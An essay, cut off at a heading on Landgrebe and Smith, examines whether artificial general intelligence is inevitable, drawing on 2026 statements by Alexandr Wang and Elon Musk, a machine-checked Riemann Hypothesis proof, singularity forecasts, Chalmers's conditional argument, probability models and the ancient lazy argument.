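# Is artificial general intelligence inevitable, or an open hypothetical?

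## The dispute and the argument at its centre

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in virtually every field. Many people who build or write about AI systems treat the arrival of both as certain, and only the date and manner as open. Others regard AGI as a hypothesis that could turn out false, or as a project that people could decide to give up. The dispute is older than the current AI models and only partly about engineering. It is also about what the laws of nature allow, what people want and how long industrial civilisation lasts.

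On 22 November 2026 two executives restated it on the social network X. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving". *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in the same post he complained of "a particular form of lazy thinking within the AI industry", by which he meant the belief that superintelligence is inevitable and that making it safe is the only problem left. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, wrote that day: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived."

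Wang's two statements are compatible if "arriving" describes the industry's present course and "not inevitable" means that the industry could change it. He used the second phrase after his post drew criticism. The longer quotations in TheWrap support that reading, because in them Wang asked the whole industry to depart from what he called the "default path". It is less clear how large a departure he had in mind. He objected to "fully unconstrained" self-improvement by AI systems and to a "handover" of society, which leaves room for building superintelligence under constraints. Lichtenberg noted that Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, most of it driven by AI infrastructure.

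### The proof behind Wang's post

Wang was reacting to a mathematical result announced on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, said he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. It states that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line in the complex plane. Mint placed Musk's post within the wider discussion of superintelligence and did not tie it to the proof.

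Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a small program, the kernel, tests whether each logical step follows from the ones before. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of formalised mathematics, declared "full confidence" in the result, in a statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, was therefore out of date in writing on 23 November that nobody had yet checked the work. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, described a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms,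 and a second, independently written kernel found no errors. A much shorter version, of about 76,000 lines, passed the same kind of check on 26 November.

Mathematicians still lack a proof they can read. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not prove outright, and *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), a note of 2 December, does not derive one necessary bound. These gaps in the explanations do not affect the machine-checked proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* said the Lean verdict was as close to confirmation as anyone can offer for now. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, but according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance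 among mathematicians.

The proof appears to be correct on the best evidence available, but it is weaker as evidence for Musk's claim. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and chose which approaches to try, though he says Claude far outpaced him towards the end. Claude's performance was extraordinary, but it was in one field and in partnership with a specialist. Superintelligence, as defined here, requires superiority in virtually every field, and Wang's post of the same day said models still needed domain-specific know-how, experimentation and what he called "plumbing" to get there. It is easier to argue that superintelligence already exists under Giella's looser definition, an intellect beyond human capability, and some people use "AGI" loosely enough to say that AGI already exists too.

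### From "destiny" to "hypothetical"

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, define AGI much as above, though they disclaim any great precision, and refer to its "still hypothetical nature". "Hypothetical" here means that AGI did not exist when they wrote, which leaves open whether its arrival is certain, likely or impossible. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they argue that because AGI is hypothetical, no understanding of present AI systems, however thorough, can establish with certainty what it would be like.

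The language of inevitability developed among writers who borrowed the term "singularity" from mathematics and physics to describe the point at which technological progress becomes so fast that its curve approaches the vertical. Fisher and Severini identify the American historian Henry Adams as a forerunner. In 1904 he extrapolated a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. In 1909 he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, but this did not happen.

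In 1983 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author, published the first outright claim that the singularity was inevitable. He held that nobody could yet predict the technical process that would produce it, and that the process was not important. In a paper for NASA ten years later, he gave three reasons for thinking it inevitable: technological progress was accelerating, machines able to improve themselves would set off an "intelligence explosion", and people would compete. The third reason was new to his argument and concerned human behaviour. Vinge argued that the first to build a superintelligent machine would gain so much that people would stop at nothing to build one.

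The inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to answer the obvious objection that exponential trends flatten. He conceded that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing fast at first and then levelling off. But each technology builds on earlier ones, and he argued that successive S-curves, each steeper than the last, add up to exponential growth overall. He named this the "Law of Accelerating Returns", traced it back to the Big Bang, and projected it forward to the fusion of human and artificial intelligence in the mid-2040s. In 2001 he called the Singularity our "destiny". Many critics have accused him of religious argument, and he invites the charge by moving from microchips to the purpose of the universe. The argument about S-curves does not depend on this cosmology, but it does require a new technology to be ready each time an old one levels off, and the fact that this has happened before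 does not guarantee that it will happen again.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar argument in 2021. He used Moore's Law, the long-observed doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a model for technology in general, and called the resulting future both "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable".

Bostrom had already offered a more guarded version in 2009. He wrote that a radical transformation, which he called "posthumanity", would come about if current technological trends continued indefinitely and superintelligence proved feasible. He thought both conditions were likely but not guaranteed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he concluded from surveys of experts that human-level machine intelligence would probably exist by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini doubt that this set his forecast apart from the older prophecies. About 68 per cent of the respondents came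 from conferences that the pollsters ran, and in the more recent survey only 31 per cent of those approached replied, so the figures may partly reflect the convictions of people who already took AGI seriously.

### Four positions

Fisher and Severini sort the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. They divide each camp into strong and weak forms.

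| Position | What its holders maintain | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strong transformationalist | The transformation is inevitable | Vinge, Kurzweil, Altman |
| Weak transformationalist | The transformation is likely, on conditions that could fail | Bostrom |
| Weak skeptic | Long-range forecasting is legitimate, but the transformationalists have the wrong growth rate or the wrong model | Theodore Modis, Graeme Snooks |
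| Strong skeptic | Nobody can usefully forecast technology so far ahead, or running a program is not enough to produce understanding | Margaret Boden, Daron Acemoglu, John Searle |

The dispute between Kurzweil and Modis, a forecaster whose early data Kurzweil used, shows how much the weak skeptics share with their opponents. Modis holds that everything subject to competition eventually meets limits, so he thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle stretch of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil has replied that they disagree only about how long the levelling-off will take. Both men fit a curve to the past and extend it, and Modis's curves have failed too. In 2005 he fitted one to internet adoption and expected use to settle at around 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini put use in the United States at about 92 per cent and still rising.

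Strong skepticism is not simply the reverse of strong transformationalism. Fisher and Severini include in it the view that intelligence can only be biological, which they attribute to Searle, a philosopher of mind. Searle's claim was narrower. He argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough to produce understanding, but he left open whether a non-biological machine with the right causal powers could think. Boden, who also worked on the philosophy of AI, and the economist Acemoglu instead decline to forecast that far ahead, and Acemoglu deliberately limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years. If AGI appeared in 2050, that would not show that either of them had been wrong to decline. Fisher and Severini also classify people by whether they expect AI to transform society, which is a separate question from whether AGI will arrive. Someone could consistently think that AGI is certain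 to arrive and that its effects will be modest.

Whether people welcome or fear AGI does not determine whether they think it is inevitable. Altman welcomes the future he calls "unstoppable". Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, analyses AI's dangers in *The Coming Wave* (2023), yet he treats exponential growth as beyond doubt and the result as almost impossible to control. The people Wang criticised also worry about safety and take AGI's arrival for granted. Others are afraid because they think there is still a choice. Giella reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, responded to Wang by calling for a ban on superintelligence, a demand that makes little sense unless a ban could work.

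In an essay of August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that he could not understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would hurry to build it. Belief in inevitability could also explain this, because a developer who thinks that somebody will build it regardless may prefer to be the one who does. This is Vinge's point about competition, with fear as an added motive.

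### The argument in four premises

The case for inevitability does not depend on Kurzweil's cosmology, or even on exponential growth. Its simplest form has four premises:

1. AGI is possible in principle: no law of nature or mathematics rules it out.
2. No technical or economic barrier is prohibitive: people can bring together the knowledge, money, materials and time that the work requires.
3. Someone will always want to build AGI and be free to do so.
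4. Civilisation lasts long enough for them to succeed.

These four premises imply that someone will eventually build AGI. Because the argument gives no date, it assumes much less than a forecast for the next decade would. It allows for slow or uneven progress, as long as progress does not stop permanently before AGI is built, whereas Fisher and Severini maintain that anyone who believes AGI is on the horizon must also believe that technology will keep advancing exponentially. A person could accept the whole argument and still not expect AGI for three hundred years.

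The conclusion depends on every premise. If only living things could be intelligent, no amount of money, ambition or time would produce AGI. If the laws of nature permit AGI but the cheapest way to build it costs more than the world can ever pay, nobody will build it. A lasting, worldwide refusal to build it would also prevent it, even if the engineering were easy, but a ban that lapsed after thirty years would only delay it. A catastrophe could also end industrial research before AGI was built, however capable and willing the researchers were. The word "always" makes the premise about willing builders slightly stronger than the argument requires, because it would be enough for somebody to be willing and free to build AGI for as long as the work takes.

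If someone gives the first premise a probability of 90 per cent, and gives each later premise 90 per cent assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. For the total to reach 99 per cent, each premise would need about 99.75 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show the difference between Vinge's position and Bostrom's quite well. A weak transformationalist need only find each premise likely, while a strong one has to be practically certain of all four, including the two that depend on human conduct and human survival.

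The Riemann proof bears mainly on the premise about technical barriers. It undercuts the expectation that machine reasoning would stall below the level of the best human mathematicians, but it doesn't settle the questions of will, freedom and survival. Wang makes the same distinction. He accepts nearly every claim about what the models will be able to do, but objects to the word "inevitable" because the companies building them could still act differently.

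## What it means to call a technology inevitable

A person could accept the four-premise argument and still agree with Wang, because "inevitable" can mean that something will happen sooner or later or that nobody could prevent it. People have also called past events necessary in at least three fundamentally different senses, according to the encyclopedia entry *Determinism in History*. For AGI, it helps to separate six meanings of "inevitable".

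| Sense | Definition | Test case |
|---|---|---|
| Possible in principle | No law of nature or mathematics rules it out | Julius Caesar wearing a watch |
| Very probable | Its probability is high, though short of certainty | At least one six in twenty throws of a die |
| Certain by a date | It is certain to happen by a stated year | The total solar eclipse of 2 August 2027 |
| Certain eventually | It is certain to happen, at no stated time | The death of everyone now alive |
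| Robust | It would still have come about had earlier events gone differently | The First World War, if it would have broken out without the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand |
| Beyond anyone's power to prevent | Nothing that anyone could do would make it much less likely | A large earthquake |

The watch example comes from *Nature and history* (Bouterse, 2016), a thesis on the philosophy of the history of science. Nothing known about watches implies that they could not have worked in 49 BC, but knowledge of ancient Rome rules out Caesar's having one. Possibility in principle is the weakest of the six senses, and it supplies only the first premise of the argument for AGI.

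An outcome can be very probable without being inevitable. Twenty throws of a die produce at least one six about 97 per cent of the time, but few people would call the six inevitable. Under Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, someone who starts at 97 per cent can still change their mind after a long run of failures, but no evidence can lower a probability of exactly 100 per cent.

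The eclipse meets nearly every definition in the table, so examples from astronomy are misleading. Usually an event meets some of the definitions but not others. For example, a large earthquake under Tokyo tomorrow is very improbable, but nobody could prevent it.

### Borretti's objection to the bare word

In *On Inevitability*, Fernando Borretti (2026) argues against the belief that superintelligence is inevitable. He objects that the word "inevitable", used without a date, "quantifies over the entire future of humanity". On that timescale, he writes, almost anything will happen, and even human extinction is inevitable, if only because of thermodynamics.

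He objects that leaving out the date lets people slide from the distant future to the present. Humans may well not be the dominant intelligence in a million years, but it does not follow that anyone should build superintelligence now. He compares that inference to reasoning that because we will certainly die some day, we might as well die today.

He proposes to fix this by replacing "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. Someone might claim, for example, that AGI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable. This is an improvement because events can refute a dated claim. If somebody declares AGI 5-inevitable in 2026 and 2031 ends without it, the claim was false. An undated claim can't be refuted this way as long as anyone is left to keep trying. A dated claim still needs a probability, because "inevitable within five years" could mean 95 per cent or 99.99 per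 cent, which are very different claims.

Borretti denies that AGI is 5-inevitable because AI development is so centralised. He counts, in effect, two frontier companies, both in the same city. He says they have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to push the frontier slightly forward, and so few people can do the work that the same ones keep moving between companies.

These facts are better evidence that governments could stop AGI than that it won't arrive within five years. Two rich companies might build AGI quickly if nobody interfered, while a technology that thousands of small workshops were pursuing might take much longer and be far harder to stop. "N-inevitable" specifies the period, but not whether the event is certain to happen in that period or impossible to prevent.

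### How yearly chances add up

Hazard rates can be used to relate claims that AGI will arrive by a given date to claims that it will arrive eventually. A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Whether anyone can meaningfully estimate AGI's hazard rate is a separate dispute, and the numbers below only illustrate how the two kinds of claim relate.

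If the hazard rate is a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance that AGI has not arrived after n years is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that it has arrived is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 5 per cent after five years, 50 per cent after 69 years, 63 per cent after a century and over 99.99 per cent after a millennium. A person with these beliefs should regard AGI as practically certain in the long run but very unlikely in the next five years. For AGI to be 5-inevitable with a probability of 99 per cent, the hazard rate would have to be about 60 per cent a year.

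A constant rate is a strong assumption. The yearly chance of AGI could fall if researchers used up the easier ideas or investors lost patience, and the long-run result then depends on how fast it falls. Suppose it is 1/100 in the first year, 1/101 in the second, 1/102 in the third and so on. The chance of no AGI after n years is then 99/100 × 100/101 × 101/102 × ..., with n terms. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, leaving 99/(99 + n). This shrinks towards zero, so AGI is still certain eventually, although the probability takes about a century to reach 50 per cent.

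Now suppose instead that each year's chance is 2 per cent smaller than the last: 1 per cent, then 0.98 per cent, then about 0.96 per cent. These chances never add up to more than 0.5, and the probability that AGI ever arrives is only about 39 per cent. In general, an event is certain to happen eventually only if the sum of its yearly chances grows without limit, or if the event is certain in some single year. Borretti's concession that almost anything will happen in the long run is therefore too broad, because it doesn't hold for an event whose yearly chance shrinks quickly enough.

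Doubt about the earlier premises also limits the total. If someone is 90 per cent confident that AGI is feasible, and gives it a 1 per cent chance of being built each year if it is, their probability that it will ever be built cannot exceed 90 per cent, however long the wait. A century without AGI should lower their confidence that it is feasible to about 77 per cent, because such a long failure is more likely if AGI cannot be built.

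### The premise that civilisation lasts

Extinction, Borretti's own example, raises a further difficulty. AGI and the end of civilisation might each be certain if the other never happened, but they cannot both be guaranteed, because nobody will build AGI if civilisation ends first.

Suppose that each year AGI has a 1 per cent chance of arriving and civilisation has a 0.1 per cent chance of permanently collapsing, ignoring the small chance of both in the same year. Neither happens in a given year with probability 0.989. AGI can arrive in year k only if neither has happened in the k − 1 years before, so the probability that it arrives then is 0.01 × 0.989ᵏ⁻¹. Adding this up over all future years gives 0.01/0.011, or about 91 per cent. In the other 9 per cent of cases, civilisation collapses first and AGI never arrives.

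| Yearly chance of AGI | Within 5 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 5% | 63% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| 1/100, 1/101, 1/102 and so on | 5% | 50% | 91% | 100% |
| Constant 1%, with a 0.1% yearly chance of permanent collapse | 5% | 61% | 91% | 91% |
| 1%, falling by 2% of itself each year | 5% | 35% | 39% | 39% |

All four cases look the same over five years, so watching AI for five more years would do little to show which is closest to the truth. Confidence that AGI will eventually arrive has to rest on a theory of why the yearly chance will not fall too far and why civilisation will survive.

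The probability that AGI ever arrives depends on the ratio between its yearly chance and that of collapse. If AGI is harder to build and its yearly chance is also only 0.1 per cent, the probability drops to 50 per cent. To reach 99 per cent, AGI must be 99 times as likely as collapse in any given year. To be equally confident that AGI will arrive, someone who expects it to take many centuries must therefore assume a much lower yearly risk of collapse than someone who expects it in twenty years.

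A collapse makes the premise false only if progress never resumes. The philosopher David Chalmers draws roughly this distinction in *The Singularity* (2010), where he notes that a nuclear war might set back technological capacity enormously and, elsewhere, that he cannot exclude a global war or a nanotechnological accident that stops progress entirely. If civilisation eventually recovered from half of all collapses, the 91 per cent in the example would rise to about 95 per cent. Chalmers also cannot exclude disasters that artificial systems cause. If such systems could cause one before reaching human level, the two hazards would not be independent, and a faster race to AGI might raise both.

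### Inevitable unless something stops it

Chalmers avoids estimating these risks by making his conclusion conditional. He defines "AI" as artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" as more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" as superintelligence, as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+, and he qualifies each step with "absent defeaters".

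A condition like this can easily make a claim empty. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument, objected to the phrase "absent defeaters" in an article carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He took it to mean absent anything that may get in the way. On that reading, the conclusion would be true whether or not superintelligence ever arrived.

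Chalmers defines a defeater more narrowly, as "anything that prevents intelligent systems (human or artificial) from manifesting their capacities" to create intelligent systems. He explicitly rejects defining it as anything that would prevent a singularity, because that would make the conclusion almost trivial. He calls defeaters situational when they are unfavourable circumstances, such as disasters or a shortage of resources. Motivational defeaters are a lack of interest in creating such systems, or active efforts to stop others from doing so.

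Chalmers could still be wrong in several ways. If human intelligence were already close to the highest level that nature allows, his conclusion would be false even though no defeater had intervened. The same would be true if each improvement led to a smaller one, with a 10 per cent gain producing 5 per cent and then 2.5 per cent, until progress stopped short of superintelligence. Pigliucci's objection therefore fails against the argument as written.

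It has some force in borderline cases, however. Chalmers admits that the line is blurred between circumstances that stop people using a capacity and circumstances in which they never had it, and he gives resource limits as an example. If the cheapest possible AGI cost more than the world could pay, he could count the cost as a defeater and keep his conclusion, or count it as a missing capacity and give the conclusion up. He says that the choice matters little for his purposes. But it matters to someone asking whether AGI will exist, because it determines whether the second of the four premises is part of the claim or a condition attached to it.

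Chalmers's conditional claim supports only a modest conclusion, as he knows. The philosopher Jesse Prinz summed up the argument as making superintelligence "likely, but not quite inevitable", and suggested that humanity might destroy itself first through disease, environmental damage or weapons. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered "perhaps so, perhaps not" and said he was happy enough with the limited conclusion. His 2010 estimates of when human-level AI would arrive were much weaker than his conditional claim. He put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

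To turn the conditional claim into an overall probability, we multiply it by the chance that no defeater occurs. If superintelligence is 99 per cent likely without defeaters, and there is a 60 per cent chance that none will occur, then the argument supports a probability of about 59 per cent, plus any chance that superintelligence arrives despite one. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people, or the machines themselves, might decline to go on. Wang could therefore accept the conditional claim without contradicting himself, and so could Ansari, who wants a ban. All three could agree that superintelligence will come unless people stop it, but disagree about whether people can or should stop it.

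### Other histories, and destiny

In *Historical Contingency* (1997), the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem defines an outcome as more necessary, and less contingent, the less sensitive it is to initial conditions. *Necessity and Possibility in Science* describes her account as the most prevalent one in the epistemology of the historical sciences. The account makes inevitability a matter of degree, which fits how Nolan describes historians' work in *The Possibilities of History*. He says they try to find out which processes were more or less inevitable.

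Robustness is almost independent of determinism, the view that each state of the world permits only one later state. Bouterse explains this by comparing two sets of possible histories, both deterministic. In one set, small differences at the start lead to very different endings, while in the other the histories converge, so a change in the past would have made little difference.

He applies this to 28 June 1914. A historian who knows only that somebody tried to kill Franz Ferdinand that day cannot rule out that the archduke survived. If his survival would have meant peace, the war was contingent, even if physics fixed the path of every bullet. If another crisis would have started the war anyway, it was inevitable in this sense.

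Whether a technology is inevitable depends on exactly what is being asked. Northcott's *Historical Necessity* (2026) also defines necessity by causal sensitivity, and concludes that it is always relative and belongs to historical explanations rather than to history itself. Ben-Menahem returned to the subject in *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009), which connects necessity with how an event is described. A large European war at some point in the 1910s may have been robust even if a war that began on 28 July 1914 was not. Similarly, "somebody builds AGI this century" would remain true under many more changes to history than "an American company builds AGI by 2030 out of language models", so evidence for the first claim is not automatically evidence for the second.

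An outcome can also become more robust over time. According to Bouterse, people who think science is contingent believe that the science of 2065 was much more fixed in 2015 than in 1915, because earlier events had ruled out many alternatives by then. AGI could likewise have been much easier to avoid in 1950 than it is now. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. If that view is right, AGI was robust from the start. A person could reject this claim about what drives history and still believe that physics determines everything.

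Calling a technology inevitable does not require history to have a purpose. Ben-Menahem sees it as a merit of her account that it allows for tendencies in history without teleology, the idea that events happen for the sake of an end. Kurzweil's "destiny" goes further, because a destiny is something humanity is supposed to fulfil. Unlike a forecast, it adds a reason to welcome the outcome, or at least not to resist it.

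Borretti calls this sort of historical necessity "a preposterous superstition". His main argument is that the trends people cite as evidence of a destiny would equally support other, mutually exclusive futures, such as uploading human minds to computers. The example is weak, because Chalmers treats human brain emulation as one route to artificial intelligence, so mind uploading and superintelligence could belong to the same future. But Borretti's conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even a trend that pointed to a single outcome would show only where events were heading, not whether anyone ought to want that outcome.

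### Likely and still preventable

People who oppose an outcome may be able to prevent it even if chance events would not. Smallpox outbreaks recurred for centuries, whoever was king and whichever traveller carried the virus, until a worldwide vaccination campaign ended them in the 1970s. In *Fatalism*, Conee describes fated things as "out of anyone's control". Smallpox was never fated in that sense, although for most of its history a forecaster would have been right to predict more outbreaks.

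The same can be true of AGI. Suppose that AGI is 95 per cent likely without an international treaty against it and 20 per cent likely with one, and that the chance of a treaty is 5 per cent. The overall probability of AGI is then (0.95 × 0.95) + (0.05 × 0.20), or about 91 per cent. That forecast would be right even though a treaty would cut the probability by 75 percentage points. The forecast is high mainly because a treaty is unlikely, which does not imply that a treaty would fail.

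A treaty would lower the probability of AGI by those 75 points, but campaigning for one would lower it by less. If a determined campaign raised the chance of a treaty from 5 to 25 per cent, the probability of AGI would fall from 91 to about 76 per cent. Someone who calls AGI "unstoppable" may mean that a treaty would not work or that no campaign could bring one about. The first claim needs evidence about enforcement, and the second needs evidence about politics.

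A claim that AGI can be prevented also needs to specify a period. In the earlier example, AGI had a 1 per cent chance of arriving each year and permanent collapse had a 0.1 per cent chance. A treaty that reduced the yearly chance of AGI to 0.1 per cent for thirty years and then lapsed would lower the probability of AGI within those thirty years from about 26 per cent to 3 per cent. It would lower the probability that AGI ever arrives only from 91 to 89 per cent. Whether the treaty is a great success or a near-total failure therefore depends on the period chosen.

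### The lazy argument

People often infer from "it will happen" that "there is no point in trying to stop it". Ancient philosophers called this the idle argument, and the classic account is in Cicero's *De Fato* ("On Fate"), written in 44 BC. In his example, either you are fated to recover from an illness or you are fated not to, and whichever it is will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. Cicero remarks that anyone who accepted this would live in complete inaction. He adds that the argument works the same way if, instead of mentioning fate, you say it has been true from all eternity that you will recover.

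He then gives the reply of Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC. The Stoics believed that everything happens by fate, so Chrysippus could not deny the premise. Instead, he distinguished simple facts from complex ones. Socrates' death on a certain day is a simple fact, because it will happen whatever he does. The birth of Laius's son, Oedipus, is complex, because Laius cannot have a son without sleeping with a woman, so fate must include both events. Likewise, if Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, it would be silly to conclude that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. Rackham's translation calls such linked events "condestinate". Recovering from an illness can be linked to calling the doctor in the same way, and then both are fated.

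The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* points out that Socrates is a poor example, because the time of his death does depend on what he does. The eclipse of 2027 is a better example of the distinction, since it will take place whatever anyone does.

The lazy argument misuses the phrase "whether or not". The *'Idle Argument' Essay* (2005) sets out the general form: if an event will occur, then it will occur whether or not you take some action. This is harmless if it means only that the event will in fact occur, whichever you in fact do. The lazy argument needs it to mean that the event would still occur if you did the opposite of what you will actually do. When a patient recovers because of a doctor's treatment, the first reading is true and the second is false. In *Fatalism*, Uzquiano finds a related error in arguments for fatalism,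 which infer that a statement about the future is necessary because it is true. It is necessary that if AGI will exist, it will exist, but it does not follow that AGI must exist.

Chrysippus's reply has limits that philosophers noticed early. The sceptic Carneades, whose objection Cicero reports next, thought the reasoning careless. He argued instead that if everything has prior causes, necessity produces everything and nothing is in our power. Since something is in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate. Calling the doctor may well be effective, but if fate settled the call too, it is hard to see how the patient was free not to make it.

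The American Philosophical Association's *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019) accepts the reply to the lazy argument but denies that it refutes fatalism, because fatalists can accept that actions have effects. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends one later version of the lazy argument as a sound objection to the Stoics. These disputes concern free will and do not justify the inference that a doctor is useless.

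That is the inference that matters for AGI. AGI needs builders, as Milo needs an opponent, along with chips, electricity and years of investment. Even if it were true today that someone will build AGI, that would not show that a ban would fail or that safety work is wasted. AGI might arrive partly because no one banned it, and safety work might be part of how it arrives. Showing that no one can prevent AGI requires showing that if some builders stopped, others would take their place. Vinge tried to show this with his argument about competition, which depends on facts about people and governments that can't be learned by analyzing the word "inevitable."

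## Whether AGI is possible in principle

The first premise of the argument for inevitability is that AGI is possible in principle. The usual reason for thinking so is that human brains are physical systems and are generally intelligent. Whatever one physical system does, another could in principle reproduce or simulate, so a machine could be generally intelligent too.

Reproducing a brain means building another physical system that works the same way, while simulating one means running a program that calculates what the brain would do. If someone could assemble a working brain atom by atom, it would be an intelligent artefact even if no computer could simulate it. The argument that AGI is possible in principle is therefore safer if it relies on reproduction. But most people who expect AGI expect it to run on computers, and several of the best-known objections apply only to computers.

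Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, noted that people were still debating whether AGI was possible. They thought Chalmers's version of the argument from the brain "defeats and/or avoids" the main philosophical objections. The argument avoids several of these objections more than it defeats them.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

To emulate a brain, as Chalmers uses the word, is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to replicate its approximate patterns of behaviour. His argument has three premises:

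1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

He concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers bases premise 1 on biology. He defines a machine as a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways. Every organ of the body appears to be one, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. For premise 2, he assumes that microphysical processes can be simulated as closely as anyone likes, so any machine can in principle be emulated from the bottom up. He also cites people's growing ability to understand and simulate biological systems. Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour.

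Premise 2 is a prediction about what people will be able to do within centuries, not only about what is possible in principle. A person can therefore reject it and still accept that AGI is possible in principle.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas attacked premise 1 in 1961, using a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel had proved that for any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic, there are true statements that the system cannot prove. Lucas argued that a person can see that such a statement is true, and so can do something that the corresponding machine cannot. The usual reply is that the person can see this only if they know the system is consistent. If the system were their own mind, they would have no way to be sure of that.

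The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can capture. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain works by applying rules to symbols. Chalmers replies that AGI doesn't have to be a conventional computer program, or even a computational system. If brains use unusual quantum processes, engineers might build devices that use them too. Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system of another kind, such as a network of simple connected units, and today's language models are networks of roughly that kind.

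Premise 1 would be false if the mind had a non-physical part that influenced behaviour. AGI might then be impossible if nobody could emulate or create that part. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence for a non-physical influence on behaviour, and he doubts that such an influence would be impossible to emulate. He still says the matter is not entirely settled.

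### The argument from evolution

Chalmers's other argument relies on evolution rather than emulation. He argues that since evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce AI before long. Unlike evolution, people have foresight and start with intelligence, so they ought to be able to do it much faster.

An opponent could reply that evolution needed supernatural help, a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or a great deal of luck. Chalmers responds by rewording both premises to refer to evolution producing intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who believes evolution needed divine intervention or extraordinary luck must then deny the first premise, which Chalmers still finds plausible.

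Luck is harder to dismiss than miracles as an explanation for human intelligence, because anyone who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve must live somewhere that it did. Even if it evolved on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would find it in their own history. Human existence therefore proves that unguided physical processes can produce general intelligence, which is enough to establish possibility in principle. But it is little evidence of how often they do, so it is weak support for the claim that AGI will arrive "before long".

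In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Pigliucci accused Chalmers, who had proposed evolving AI inside a computer, of blurring natural selection, artificial selection, physical evolution and virtual evolution. He is right that these differ. Organisms evolved in a physical world that already existed, while a programmer would have to create both the organisms and a world demanding enough to make intelligence useful. This could make simulated evolution require a huge amount of computation, but it doesn't show that it is impossible in principle.

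### Deutsch's dichotomy

The physicist David Deutsch, whom Barnum (2012) credits with the idea of a universal quantum computer, defends a much more general claim in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. According to a passage in the reading notes *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, every physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or "achievable, given the right knowledge". One of his examples, in the excerpts published as *The Beginning of Infinity*, is a simple nuclear fusion reactor. Nobody can build one yet, but physicists are confident that no law forbids it, so he concludes that it is only a matter of knowing how. Barnum's review notes that Deutsch also asks in the book whether people will create artificial intelligence.

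Brains show that the laws of nature allow matter to be generally intelligent. If those laws also allow people to build AGI, then on Deutsch's view people lack only the knowledge of how to do it.

Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* considers the complaint that Deutsch's dichotomy is a tautology: if we know how to solve a problem, we know how to solve it. It replies that the substantive claim is Deutsch's further one, that there are no barriers to knowledge. This is a fair defence, but it means he is making two claims, and the dichotomy is much safer than the other. A technology could be physically possible even if the knowledge needed to build it were unattainable. Deutsch himself claims only that people can solve any given problem, not that they will.

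His dichotomy also covers transformations "in a given time with given resources", and whether a transformation is possible can depend on those limits. No law of physics forbids sending a probe to the nearest star, which is about four light years away, but relativity forbids the probe from arriving within a year. Similarly, AGI could be possible in principle even if no one could build it by 2030 with the computers available.

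### Landgrebe and Smith's case against AGI
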